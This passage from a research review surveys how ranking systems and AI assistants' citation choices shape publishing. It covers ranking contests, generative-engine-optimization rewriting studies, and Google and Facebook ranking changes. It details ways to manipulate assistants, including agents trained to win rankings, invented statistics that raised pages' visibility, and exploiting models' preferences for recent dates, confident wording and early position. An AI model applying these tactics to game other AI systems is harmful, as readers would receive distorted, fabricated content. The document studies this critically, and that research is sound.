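Goren and Tennenholtz explain their results with a model from economics called an information cascade, in which people sensibly ignore what they know and follow those who acted before them. Suppose headphone reviewers decide one after another whether to add a comparison table. Each has a private hunch, right two times in three, about whether the assistant rewards tables. Reviewers can see what earlier reviewers chose but not whether it worked. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they follow their own hunch.

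If the first two reviewers leave the table out, the third should leave it out too, even with a hunch in favour, because two hunches outweigh one. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from the third's choice, so the same reasoning applies to the fourth and everyone after. With these numbers, the reviewers settle on the wrong choice one time in five. That is better than a reviewer deciding alone, who would be wrong one time in three, but far worse than if the reviewers had pooled all their hunches.

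The contests fit this model only loosely because students saw ranks as well as texts, and a rank is direct evidence about the ranking rule. A student who copied the planted text may have been learning from false feedback instead of following a crowd. The distinction matters for citation because better information about what an assistant rewards would break up a cascade but reinforce herding on a feature the assistant actually rewards.

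### Several queries and AI writing tools

Assistants often run several searches for one question. Alongside their theory, Nachimovsky and Raiber tested this situation in contests where 84 students competed over ten rounds. Each text had to rank for three phrasings of the same question. Bots using GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, wrote two of the five texts in each game, again without the students' knowledge. Losing texts generally became more like the winners, as before. Vocabulary had often narrowed in 2017, but here it became more varied over time, perhaps because each text had to cover three queries.

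How often one text won all three queries depended on the ranking method. Under a rule that combined nine measures, about two thirds of the texts that won any query won all three, compared with fewer than 9% under a neural ranker that used the language model BERT to match texts to queries. Authors found it much harder to satisfy every phrasing with one text when the ranker was sensitive to small differences between the phrasings.

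Students could use AI writing tools in half of the contests. Texts from these contests were less similar to the previous round's texts than texts from the other contests were, and judges rated them slightly better. At least four of five judges accepted 71% of them, compared with 61% of texts from the other contests.

Students also shared 44 of their prompts to these tools, and 24 included a previous winner. This is direct evidence that authors used winners as models, which the 2017 contests couldn't provide. It also complicates the finding about similarity, because the researchers measured similarity by shared words, so a text could count as different even if an AI tool had paraphrased the winner.

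### Bots and trained agents as authors

In *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification*, Goren and Tennenholtz (2020) built a bot that edits a text by replacing one sentence with a sentence from a higher-ranked text. It chooses the swap by weighing the likely gain in rank against how well the new sentence fits its surroundings. The researchers trained it partly on tests in which people tried to spot the replaced sentence.

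The researchers entered the bot in 15 live contests against students. After one edit, its average rank improved from 3.1 to 2.7, while the students' average worsened from 3.2 to 3.4. The share of its texts that judges rated as high quality fell from 100% to 93%, slightly above the students' 90%. Its texts stayed as relevant as before. With only 15 queries, they didn't test these differences for statistical significance. When the bot kept editing for two more rounds, quality fell each time, partly because it could insert the same sentence twice.

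The bot is designed to copy from higher-ranked texts, so its edits can keep a text readable and relevant, but they add nothing that those texts didn't already contain.

Large language models can now edit documents from a prompt to improve their ranking. In *Automatic Document Editing for Improved Ranking*, Bardas, Mordo and colleagues (2025) found that their best prompts compared well with human editors and a strong earlier editing method.

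Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025), in *RLRF*, trained models to win ranking contests. They simulated contests on 450 queries, with five AI agents revising their texts for 30 rounds. They kept the top and bottom texts from each ranking, then made a model more likely to write texts like the top ones and less likely to write texts like the bottom ones. The model was not given the ranking rule or any scores.

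The researchers tested trained agents on new queries against four untrained rivals, so an agent no better than the rest would win 20% of rounds. The best agent used Mistral, the weakest of the four models before training, and won 60% of rounds against rivals built on other models. When the researchers trained it instead on rankings of several rewrites of a single text, with no competitors, it won only 29%. Learning how rivals respond therefore mattered, as did learning what the ranker preferred. Training helped less for an agent based on Llama, which won 24% of rounds, the same as its best rival.

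Some of this skill carried over to other ranking methods. An agent trained with one ranker won between 44% and 58% of rounds under three others, though an agent trained with a different ranker won only 27% to 29%. This fits Hardt and colleagues' warning that outsiders can often infer a secret rule from its decisions. An assistant's varying citations would make that harder.

Publishers may also gain by writing with the model that ranks their text. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) found in experiments that an AI author was better at promoting its text when it used the same language model as the ranker.

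### How alike human and AI texts become

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which AI agents take the place of students. It compares the simulator's contests with a student contest from *Ameliorating the Herding Effect Driven by Search Engines using Diversity-Based Ranking* (Mordo, Reinman and colleagues, 2025), which found that diversifying search results reduces herding. The contests compared had four authors per query and used the same ranking method. The agents all used Llama 3.1, a small open model, but each had a different persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor.

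| Measure | Students | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different texts among the four, after seven rounds | 3.8 | 3.6 to 3.75 |
| Quality of top texts, out of 3 | 2.05 to 2.15 | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Relevance of top texts | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Wins of the best author, relative to chance | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |

The AI agents' texts were more alike than the students', and successive winners resembled one another more. The agents and students differed little in outright copies after seven rounds, but the simulations ran for 30. With Gemma 2, another small model, only about half of the five texts were still different from one another by the end. The agents also revised less as the rounds went on, instead of rewriting endlessly as some game models predict. This may be because of how the language models respond to repeated prompts, not because the contest reached an equilibrium.

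This comparison doesn't show that AI authors are inherently more prone to herding than people. It set four copies of one model against four different people, and the prompt told the agents to stay close to the same original text. Mordo and colleagues acknowledge that this shared configuration may explain why the agents' texts were similar. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's contests, each student directed the AI tools separately, and the texts became less alike. Whether AI makes the web more uniform may therefore depend on how many publishers use the same model with similar instructions.

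The choice of language model had the largest effect on the simulated contests, followed by the prompt. Switching between three ranking methods made almost no difference to how similar the texts became. If the same were true when an assistant chooses pages to cite, its operator could do little to reduce uniformity by changing how the assistant matches pages to queries. However, all three methods rewarded a text only for matching the query, not for differing from its rivals.

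Telling the agents not to copy produced more distinct texts, but the texts were lower in quality and relevance in most rounds, so some of what agents copied from winners was evidently useful to readers.

### From the contests to the web

The organisers' control over what authors see comes at the price of an unusually simple kind of publishing.

A 150-word text with no reporting behind it is easy to copy, and students lost nothing by abandoning their original material. The contests therefore probably overstate herding among publishers that do their own measurements or reporting, and better reflect sites that rewrite what is already known.

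Grade bonuses are also a weak substitute for income. In the first half of the 2017 contests, when every loser earned half as much credit as the winner, many students barely revised their texts. From round five, the organisers gave more credit for first place and none below third. The share of texts stuffed with repeated keywords then gradually rose, which Raifer and colleagues attribute to the higher stakes. Without a comparison group, the timing is only suggestive, but it implies that publishers competing for money might both work harder and game the rankings more.

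Contestants also had clearer feedback than publishers do. They faced about four rivals and saw a complete ranking after every round. A publisher competes with far more pages and sees only a few citations, which may change when someone asks the same question again. It may not be able to tell which page to copy, and it will take longer to notice if it copies the wrong one. An assistant can also use a page that isn't ranked first, so a text that adds one missing fact may be cited even if it could never have won one of these contests.

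Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland looked for the same behaviour on the real web in *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020). They took 9,986 pages that ranked high for 200 queries in a 2009 collection, found earlier versions of most of them in the Internet Archive, and ranked those versions for each month of 2008. Pages that reached first place after at least three months below it had become more similar to the previous month's top page. Over the year, pages also came to use more of the query's words.

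Both patterns match the contests, but they could have arisen without copying. The researchers chose pages that ranked high in 2009, so earlier versions would tend to fit the queries less well even if the pages' authors had changed them for unrelated reasons. The researchers also produced the rankings themselves with a standard method, and say they have no explicit evidence that the authors were trying to rank for those queries.

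## Experiments on rewriting pages to win citations

In rewriting experiments, researchers edit the pages, usually with a language model, rather than leaving the edits to authors as the ranking contests did. They then compare how an assistant treats the old and new versions of a page. The results show what a publisher would gain from a change in writing, but not whether publishers make the change, because no publisher takes part.

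### The origin of the 40% figure

Written answers don't list pages in order, so *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) measures a page's visibility by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite it. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally, and earlier sentences count for more. Suppose an answer about headphones has three sentences of equal length. The first cites a review site, the second cites a rival site, and the third cites both. The review site gets 50% of the words, or 56% after weighting for position.

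For each of 1,000 test questions, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. Then a language model rewrote one randomly chosen page, and GPT-3.5 answered again. The researchers tried nine rewriting tactics, including adding statistics, quotations or references, simplifying the language, and stuffing the page with words from the question.

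The original page had an average share of 19.3% of an answer's text. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2% and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The paper's claim that generative engine optimization (GEO) can increase visibility by up to 40% therefore refers to a gain of about eight percentage points in this share, not to 40% more citations or visitors. On Perplexity, adding quotations increased a page's share by about a fifth and adding statistics increased it by 9%.

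The measure also doesn't account for whether an addition is true. One rewrite added "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article that had no such figure, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%.

### The same tactics on newer models

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested these tactics again on the same questions with newer open models. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 204 web pages, with 40 test questions per page and GPT-4.1 mini writing the answers. It also recorded how often the answer cited the page at all. It appears to be the study behind a December 2026 news report, *Adding Stats & Quotes Barely Moved AI Citations, Study Finds* (Southern, 2026).

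For each tactic, the first three columns of the table show the relative change in a page's share of the answer. The last column shows the change in the page's citation rate, which was 57% before rewriting.

| Tactic | GPT-3.5 (Aggarwal and colleagues) | gpt-oss-120b (Sourirajan and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini (Tian and colleagues) | GPT-4.1 mini, citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | +10% | −1% | +2 points |
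| Statistics | +31% | +15% | +5% | +4 points |
| Polished prose | +28% | +9% | +1% | +4 points |
| References | +27% | +8% | +3% | +4 points |
| Technical terms | +18% | +7% | −11% | −1 point |
| Simpler language | +14% | +10% | +21% | +15 points |
| Keyword stuffing | −8% | +2% | +9% | +6 points |

Adding quotations was the best tactic in 2023 but made almost no difference with GPT-4.1 mini. Adding statistics did slightly better, but its small gain in citation rate disappeared when Tian and colleagues had the model select its evidence before writing. Simplifying the language was the only tactic that raised every measure by at least 10%. It probably helps readers too, as long as the rewrite keeps the details they need. The three experiments also differed in their instructions and pages, so the newer models may not be the only reason the gains shrank.

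In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit. They tested similar tactics on more than 1,900 queries about retail products, video games, books, news, debates and general questions, and measured whether rewriting a page moved its citation earlier in the answer. With GPT-4o mini, only three of more than 50 combinations of tactic and subject gave a statistically significant improvement, all for retail products or video games. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, none did. Adding statistics moved pages back by half a place on general questions and 0.8 places on debates.

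Puerto and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2023 results to the different measure used, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because with GPT-4.1 mini, adding quotations didn't increase a page's share of the answer either.

### Repairing what a page lacks

Tian and colleagues also built a tool that compares an uncited page with a cited rival, identifies the problem and edits only the relevant part. It raised the citation rate from 57% to 80% while changing about 5% of the text. The other methods changed 25%.

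To design the tool, they examined 949 cases in which an assistant had cited one page and passed over another. In 66% of them, the uncited page lacked information needed to answer the question, such as when a page about British tax deadlines came up for a question about American ones. In 24%, the software had trouble reading the page. Poor presentation explained only 5%. A language model assigned these labels, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample.

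If the diagnosis is right, the headphone site would improve its page by adding the measurement readers ask about, or by moving it to a part of the page that crawlers can read. But the tool could also fill a gap with something false. The researchers checked how similar its edits were to the original page, which doesn't show whether a new fact is true.

### Retrieval and position

Most of these experiments give the model a fixed set of pages. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that they therefore measure the effect of rewriting only on pages that an assistant has already retrieved. Rewriting can also affect whether the assistant retrieves a page. Sourirajan and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark, SAGEO Arena, in which tactics that worked on a fixed set often failed once pages had to get through retrieval and ranking.

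Tian and colleagues tested their repairs with a small search index, in which each page competed with others for ten places. With 50 competitors, the repairs raised a page's chance of being retrieved from 52% to 67%, and a retrieved page's chance of being cited from 85% to 89%. More than four fifths of the overall gain came from retrieval. However, their search method ranked pages by the words they shared with the question, so adding those words to a page helped directly. Chen and Koudas found that shared words had little to do with rank in ChatGPT's searches, so the same edits may help less there.

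A page's position among the retrieved pages can matter more than its wording. Puerto and colleagues found that putting a retail product first in the model's input moved its citation up by 2.8 places on average, compared with 0.4 for the best rewriting tactic. The products were in no meaningful order, so the model was responding to position alone. The effect's size varies between experiments. *AI Citation Test Finds Source Order Matters Less Than It Looks* (Southern, September 2026) describes a controlled test in which order had less influence than the raw data suggested.

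This preference gives publishers a reason to pursue a high search ranking by traditional means. Whether that produces better pages depends on what the search engine rewards.

### When competitors rewrite too

A publisher's gain from rewriting also depends on how many rivals do the same. Puerto and colleagues applied the same tactic to a growing share of competing pages. The average gain shrank steadily and approached zero when the tactic was applied to every page.

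This result is partly arithmetic, because one page can't move up unless another moves down. But each publisher would still have paid for the rewriting and gained nothing, like the two headphone sites under the linear rule.

Rewriting every page can also redistribute credit. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages, the top Google result lost 30% of its visibility on average, while the fifth gained 115%. They saw this as an opportunity for small publishers, who often rank low. If the fifth page started with a small share of the answer, a few extra words could double it, and the percentages would exaggerate the shift. Readers would benefit only if the lower-ranked page deserved the extra credit, which this experiment doesn't show.

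Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the pages competing with a given page and choose a combination of rewriting tactics, from a list of 15, to suit them. With gpt-oss-120b, the trained model raised a page's share from 20% to 33%, while the best single tactic, making the text more concise, raised it to 23%. The trained model also lost less of its advantage than other methods as more rivals rewrote their pages. The answering model stayed the same throughout, so the tests don't show what happens when an operator adapts its policy.

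### Rewritten pages on the live web

In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) put rewritten pages online for current assistants to read. They invented 80 brands and published six pages for each, all describing a product with the same specifications and almost the same price. One page used text from a template, and the other five each used a different rewriting method. One method added statistics, and another, CORE, repeatedly revised its text in response to rankings.

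The researchers gave ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. They gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the text of the pages instead. The table shows average ranks, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

| Page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.28 | 4.88 | 5.84 | 1.85 |
| Added statistics | 3.18 | 3.83 | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| CORE | 1.74 | 2.01 | 2.21 | 5.56 |

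The products were essentially the same, so a page couldn't rank higher because its product was better. At most, a rewrite made the description clearer, and adding statistics didn't reliably do even that. The instructions for adding statistics allowed hypothetical data, and an automated checker flagged all 80 of the resulting descriptions for numbers that the specifications didn't support. One included a claim of an "18% improvement in heat retention". These pages still ranked higher than the originals on average with all three assistants, so adding unsupported numbers would have been an effective way to game the rankings.

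The original pages did badly on ChatGPT and Grok partly because all five competitors had been optimized. An honest publisher in that position would be under pressure to rewrite too. Claude ranked the originals best on average, so publishers writing for different assistants could face opposite incentives.

The averages may overstate CORE's advantage. Its final revisions used feedback from ChatGPT's own rankings, which may have helped it on ChatGPT. When the researchers gave ChatGPT only the brand's main page and left it to open the product pages itself, CORE came first for 46% of brands instead of 76%.

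The order of the addresses also mattered. With equal prices, CORE came first on ChatGPT for 94% of brands when its page was at the head of the list and 74% when it was at the end. On Gemini, it came first for 83% when the order was random, but only 29% at the head of the list and 24% at the end. Something other than a simple preference for early or late pages must have affected the Gemini results, because the rate dropped at both ends.

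In all these tests, the researchers told the assistants which pages to read, so the results don't show whether the rewritten pages would have turned up in an ordinary search. In a smaller ChatGPT test with the same limitation, Tian and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to fetch the pages, and their targeted repairs raised the citation rate from 39% to 48%.

### Which kinds of text models favour

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) isolated individual page features more strictly. They gave six models pairs of product reviews that differed in one feature and recorded which review each model cited first. They used invented brand names and tested both orders for every feature except position. They ran 252,000 trials in total.

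The table gives their estimates for GPT-5.2. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that the model's first citation was to the page with the feature about 30 times for every time it was to the other page. The last two columns show how a publisher could respond to each preference.

| Feature | Odds of being cited first | Improvement | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the right product | Over 10,000 to 1 | Answer a question that readers have | Make a thin page for every likely query |
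| Dated 2026 instead of 2019 | Over 10,000 to 1 | Test the product again | Change only the date |
| Gives specifications | 243 to 1 | Add accurate details | Invent them |
| Gives a price | 30 to 1 | Keep the price current | Show a price no shop offers |
| Sounds confident | 4.8 to 1 | Resolve the doubt | Delete a caveat that still applies |
| Offers evidence | 2.1 to 1 | Run a test | Claim a test that never happened |

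The two reviews were so similar that even a slight preference could decide almost every trial, which explains the highest odds. Pages on the open web differ in many ways, so a recent date would give a publisher a much smaller advantage there.

Relevance affected GPT-5.2's choices far more than evidence did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded much more strongly to evidence, but it too had only the two texts and couldn't check whether a test had taken place. Without that check, a preference for evidence rewards a publisher as much for inventing a test as for running one. The preference for confidence is riskier still, because it is easier for a publisher to delete "might" than to find out whether the claim is true.

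Layout made little difference in these trials, but Sourirajan and colleagues found that adding structure increased a page's share of the answer by 15% with one model and 5% with another. Field data from Chen and Koudas are closer to the trial results. When Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website, commonly recommended additions such as question-and-answer blocks and summary boxes no longer appeared to have an effect.

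Asking an assistant what it prefers isn't a reliable alternative to these tests. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) gave models two paragraphs that supported opposite answers to a disputed question and recorded which answer each model gave. The answers correlated little with which paragraphs the models called convincing when asked directly.

### Familiar names and AI-written text

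Names can influence a model even when the rest of the text stays the same. In controlled experiments, Chen and Koudas found that brand names changed the models' choices. Kong and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with invented brands. At first, each product's name included the name of the method used to rewrite its page. When they switched to neutral names, ChatGPT's average ranking of the pages with added statistics improved from 3.06 to 2.46.

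Tian and colleagues suspect a similar preference for well-known sources. Their tool expanded a university's page about a machine learning course, but the model still cited the online course company Coursera when asked about the best courses. They attribute this to Coursera's reputation, though they didn't test this explanation by swapping the names.

If an AI assistant preferred familiar names, a small headphone site could earn more citations by placing its review in a famous magazine, or by spending on publicity instead of measurements. The magazine would improve the review if its editors checked the results, but if they printed the same text unchanged, the review would earn more citations without becoming more useful.

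These experiments can't easily isolate a preference for AI-written text because a language model does the rewriting for every tactic. The closest test is the tactic that only polishes a page's prose, which raised visibility by 28% with GPT-3.5 but by 9% with gpt-oss-120b and 1% with GPT-4.1 mini. Puerto and colleagues found no significant benefit from this tactic on any subject. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also preferred the template text to most of the AI rewrites, though a template is a poor substitute for human writing.

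These results don't suggest that newer models generally prefer AI-written text. A model may still favour text it generated itself, as Nachimovsky and colleagues found in their ranking experiments. That would reward publishers for rewriting their pages with whichever model their readers use, even if the rewrite added no information.

### Whether the answers improve

Researchers can test for gaming by checking whether a rewrite improves the assistant's answer as well as the page's visibility. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), which introduced the rewriting method AutoGEO, measures both. Tian and colleagues also measured both for their targeted repairs, using 50 pages and three models.

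| Model writing the answer | Citation rate, before and after | Insight score of the answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57% to 80% | 40 to 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% to 85% | 65 to 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% to 55% | 57 to 61 |

The publisher clearly gained in every case, while the answers became slightly more insightful with two models and slightly less insightful with the third. An answer draws on several pages, so a real improvement to one page might barely change the answer's score. But an operator who watched only citation rates would see a large success, even though readers got almost the same answer.

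## What earlier changes in search and feed ranking did to publishing

Search engines and social networks have changed their ranking rules many times, and publishers whose income depended on them had to respond. These episodes are the closest precedent for what assistants might do to writing. Most of the evidence concerns traffic, because analytics firms measure it every month and nobody regularly measures how much care goes into articles. But a site can lose half its readers without changing a word, so traffic data alone can't show that a ranking change affected what people wrote.

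### Panda and the content farms

Demand Media, which ran the how-to site eHow, chose topics using software that analyzed what people typed into search engines and estimated how much advertising revenue an article on each topic would earn over several years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* (2012), more than 7,000 writers produced 5,000 articles and videos a day for $10 to $20 apiece. Critics called such companies content farms.

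In February 2011 Google announced a change, nicknamed Panda, that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) described the change as meant to lower the ranking of sites that copied others or weren't very useful, and to raise sites with original research and in-depth reports. Google checked the result against the sites that users of a new browser extension had chosen to block, and found that Panda addressed 84% of the several dozen blocked most. In April, Google extended the change to all English-language users and began to use some of the blocking data in the ranking, so the data were no longer an independent check.

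Demand Media's audience fell from 75.5 million in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July. The company's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to US regulators, attributes the drop to Google's search changes, mainly their effect on eHow, which got 54% of its page views from Google searches.

The company then changed what it published. The Los Angeles Times reported that it required eHow's contract writers to have expertise in their subjects, removed thousands of redundant articles and halved its spending on cheap how-to articles. It put more money into semi-professional video. The company's accounts confirm much of this. Removing content led to a $5.9 million accounting charge, and Demand Media reported that its investment in intangible assets fell 59% from a year earlier in the last quarter of 2011 because it spent less on eHow content.

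Demand Media could react quickly because it commissioned work only when the predicted return was high enough. Suppose an article costs $15 and would earn $20 over its lifetime. If a ranking change cuts those earnings by 30%, to $14, the article would lose money and the company would not commission it. Few publishers calculate returns this explicitly, so Demand Media probably responded more sharply than most.

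This is strong evidence that a ranking change altered a publisher's output, because the company linked the two in a regulatory filing. The evidence that the writing improved is weaker, because nobody compared the new articles with the old ones. The episode would not have shown up in annual totals. Page views on the company's own sites rose 26% in 2011 and its revenue grew from $253 million to $325 million, partly because eHow's losses came late in the year and other sites grew.

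The changes didn't restore eHow's audience. Its US visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to comScore figures in the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. In early 2014, revenue from the company's own sites was down 32%, excluding a business it had acquired (TheDomains, 2014). Meanwhile, its chief executive had turned to videos, photos and humour that people would share on Facebook, so the company was responding to Google's ranking partly by producing content for a different ranking.

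### Product reviews and the helpful-content updates

In August 2022 Google began a series of "helpful content" updates, meant to lower the ranking of pages written mainly to attract search visits. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tracked search results for product reviews through the first year of these updates. They collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", first on 24 August 2022 and then about every two weeks from 26 October 2022 to 19 September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service, and also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo.

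For comparison, the researchers ran the same queries on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks a fixed collection of popular pages by simple word matching. Publishers have no reason to write for it. The table shows how many results contained affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader buys the product. It also shows how they classified the sites that appeared most often.

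| | Google | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Frequent sites that really test products | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Frequent sites that mass-produce reviews | 16% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Frequent sites that are spam | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

On average, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links and used more repetitive language. This doesn't show that search engines reward affiliate links, because a site that earns commissions may spend more on search engine optimization.

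Spam sites often vanished from Google's results within two weeks of an update. The helpful-content update of August 2022 and the product-review update of September 2022 together had the largest effect. Between updates, however, pages with affiliate links slowly became more common again. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, but vocabulary became more repetitive on all the search engines. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that search engines and spammers are in a constant struggle, each adjusting to the other.

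The pattern resembles the cycles of refitting and gaming in performative prediction. But search results can change because publishers rewrite their pages, because new sites replace old ones or because the search engine changes again, and the study doesn't measure these causes separately. It does include some direct evidence of publishers' behaviour, such as spam sites that began as apparently genuine review sites and later switched to mass listings copied from Amazon.

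Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggests that an established publisher can profit by adding a section of low-quality reviews. Google now has a policy against "parasite SEO", the practice of placing pages on an established site to exploit its ranking. Google defends the policy against a European Commission investigation in *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*.

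The effect of the helpful-content updates on independent sites is much less clear. Many owners of small sites blamed the update of 14 September 2023 for steep traffic losses. Bevendorff and colleagues last collected results only five days after that update began, and Google's updates usually take up to two weeks to roll out. They also analysed only the most frequent sites individually, which leaves out most small publishers. In March 2024 Google folded the helpful-content system into its main ranking, so later losses could have come from any part of that ranking.

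Even reliable figures for those losses would cover only traffic. If the small headphone site lost half its visitors, its owner's records could show when that happened, but not whether Google had misjudged the site. The owner might have responded by testing more headphones, testing fewer or changing nothing, and the traffic figures wouldn't show which.

### Newspapers and Facebook's feed

Researchers have measured changes in content more directly on Facebook. Many newspapers promote their print articles online. Facebook's ranking gives editors no reason to change the printed version, so the print edition can serve as a comparison.

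In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its feed to show more high-quality news and fewer uninformative posts. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that their coverage of substantive political issues on Facebook rose by about 30%. The increase was politically balanced, except that coverage of the Left Party, which newspapers had previously underrepresented, grew disproportionately. This is the clearest case of a ranking change that encouraged something useful, though newspapers may have shared more of the political articles they already had without doing more reporting.

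*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) made the same kind of comparison for US newspapers. On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content in users' feeds. Shen matched 3,202 Facebook posts from the three weeks before and after the announcement with the print headlines of the same articles, then scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more common among Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

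Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.34 extra points in the Facebook post before the announcement and 0.63 afterward. Editors seem to have rewritten headlines less for the feed once political posts were likely to reach fewer people. This doesn't mean their posts became more moderate, since a slanted print headline now tended to come with a more slanted post than before.

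The number of posts and their emotional tone didn't change. Average views per post fell by about 27%, while comments and shares per view stayed the same, so the feed had changed more than readers' tastes. But the slant score is crude. One *New York Times* article scored 0 in print and −7.17 online, apparently because only the online headline used the Affordable Care Act's full name.

Shen also estimates that about 90% of the extra slant in online headlines would disappear if Facebook stopped giving ideology additional weight. This figure comes from a model of how readers and newspapers make choices and how the feed selects what to show, so it depends on many more assumptions than the estimate of the change in headlines.

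Facebook kept reducing the visibility of news. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to news organizations' posts fell by 78% over those years. A loss that large could lead newspapers to stop writing for Facebook altogether, but counts of reactions don't measure changes in what newspapers wrote.

### Facebook's 2018 change

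In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that produced "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, *Wall Street Journal*, 2021) reported on internal documents about the change. Facebook measured the change's success with a points system in which a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. It then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected. The reported values don't distinguish grateful comments from furious ones.

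Facebook's ranking change is the best-documented case of people saying they altered their content because of a new algorithm. Facebook's researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and similar complaints came from Taiwan and India.

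Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in 2018 that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed post about things white people say, which drew 16,000 comments, many criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's videos and its articles on animals and self-care struggled to find an audience.

These accounts are specific, and several organizations in different countries gave them independently. But they are estimates and complaints from organizations that wanted more reach, and blaming the algorithm is a convenient excuse for a party that attacks its opponents. Hagey and Horwitz don't report a count of the Polish party's posts before and after the change. They cite a security company's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose 43% over 15 months,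 but that period began with clashes over Catalan independence, which alone could have caused the increase.

Traffic fell for many publishers too. BuzzFeed's traffic dropped by 13% in the first half of 2018 compared with the previous six months, and traffic to Topix, a site known for local forums, dropped by 53%. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local US parties, which suggests that the change may have doubled the shares of Republican posts relative to Democratic ones by early 2019. Democrats were posting more often at the time, so a party's reach could move in the opposite direction from how much it posted.

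Facebook defended the change, saying it wanted to improve people's experience by prioritizing posts that inspire interactions, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. A spokesman also said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, the company's formal reply to the newspaper's series, Clegg (2021) rejects the charge that Facebook ignores inconvenient research and accuses the newspaper of selective quotation. The reply doesn't address what the parties and publishers said about their own posts.

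Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will exploit any optimization in some way, and that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

The documents also show why Facebook was slow to correct the problem. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to spread through long chains of shares, after tests showed that this reduced false content. When staff proposed extending the change, Mark Zuckerberg said he wouldn't launch it if it greatly reduced meaningful interactions, the same measure that had caused the problem. An assistant's operator could make the same mistake by rejecting a better way of choosing sources because users click or return slightly less often.

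### When links disappear

In December 2014, Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News, which lists headlines and short extracts from many publishers, after Spain passed a law requiring payment for extracts. To study the effect of losing its links, Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, compared people who had used Google News with similar people who hadn't. After the closure, the users read about 20% less news overall, and their page views on publishers' own sites fell by 10%, mostly at small publishers. They read less breaking news, hard news and news that their favourite sites covered poorly.

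Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8 to 14% relative to outlets in France and Italy. This is hard to reconcile with the other study's estimate of a 10% fall among Google News users, because only some readers used Google News and the overall fall should therefore be smaller. Part of the gap may arise because one study measured visits and the other measured page views. Both studies nevertheless show that Google News sent publishers more readers than it took away.

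*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) summarizes studies of two other episodes that support the same conclusion. Calzada and Gil found that Google News's adoption of an opt-in policy in Germany in October 2014 had a smaller effect than the episode in Spain, with the significant losses concentrated among outlets that opted out. Chiou and Tucker studied a period when Google News temporarily removed articles from the Associated Press, a news agency, and concluded that Google News's extracts had increased visits to publishers' sites on balance.

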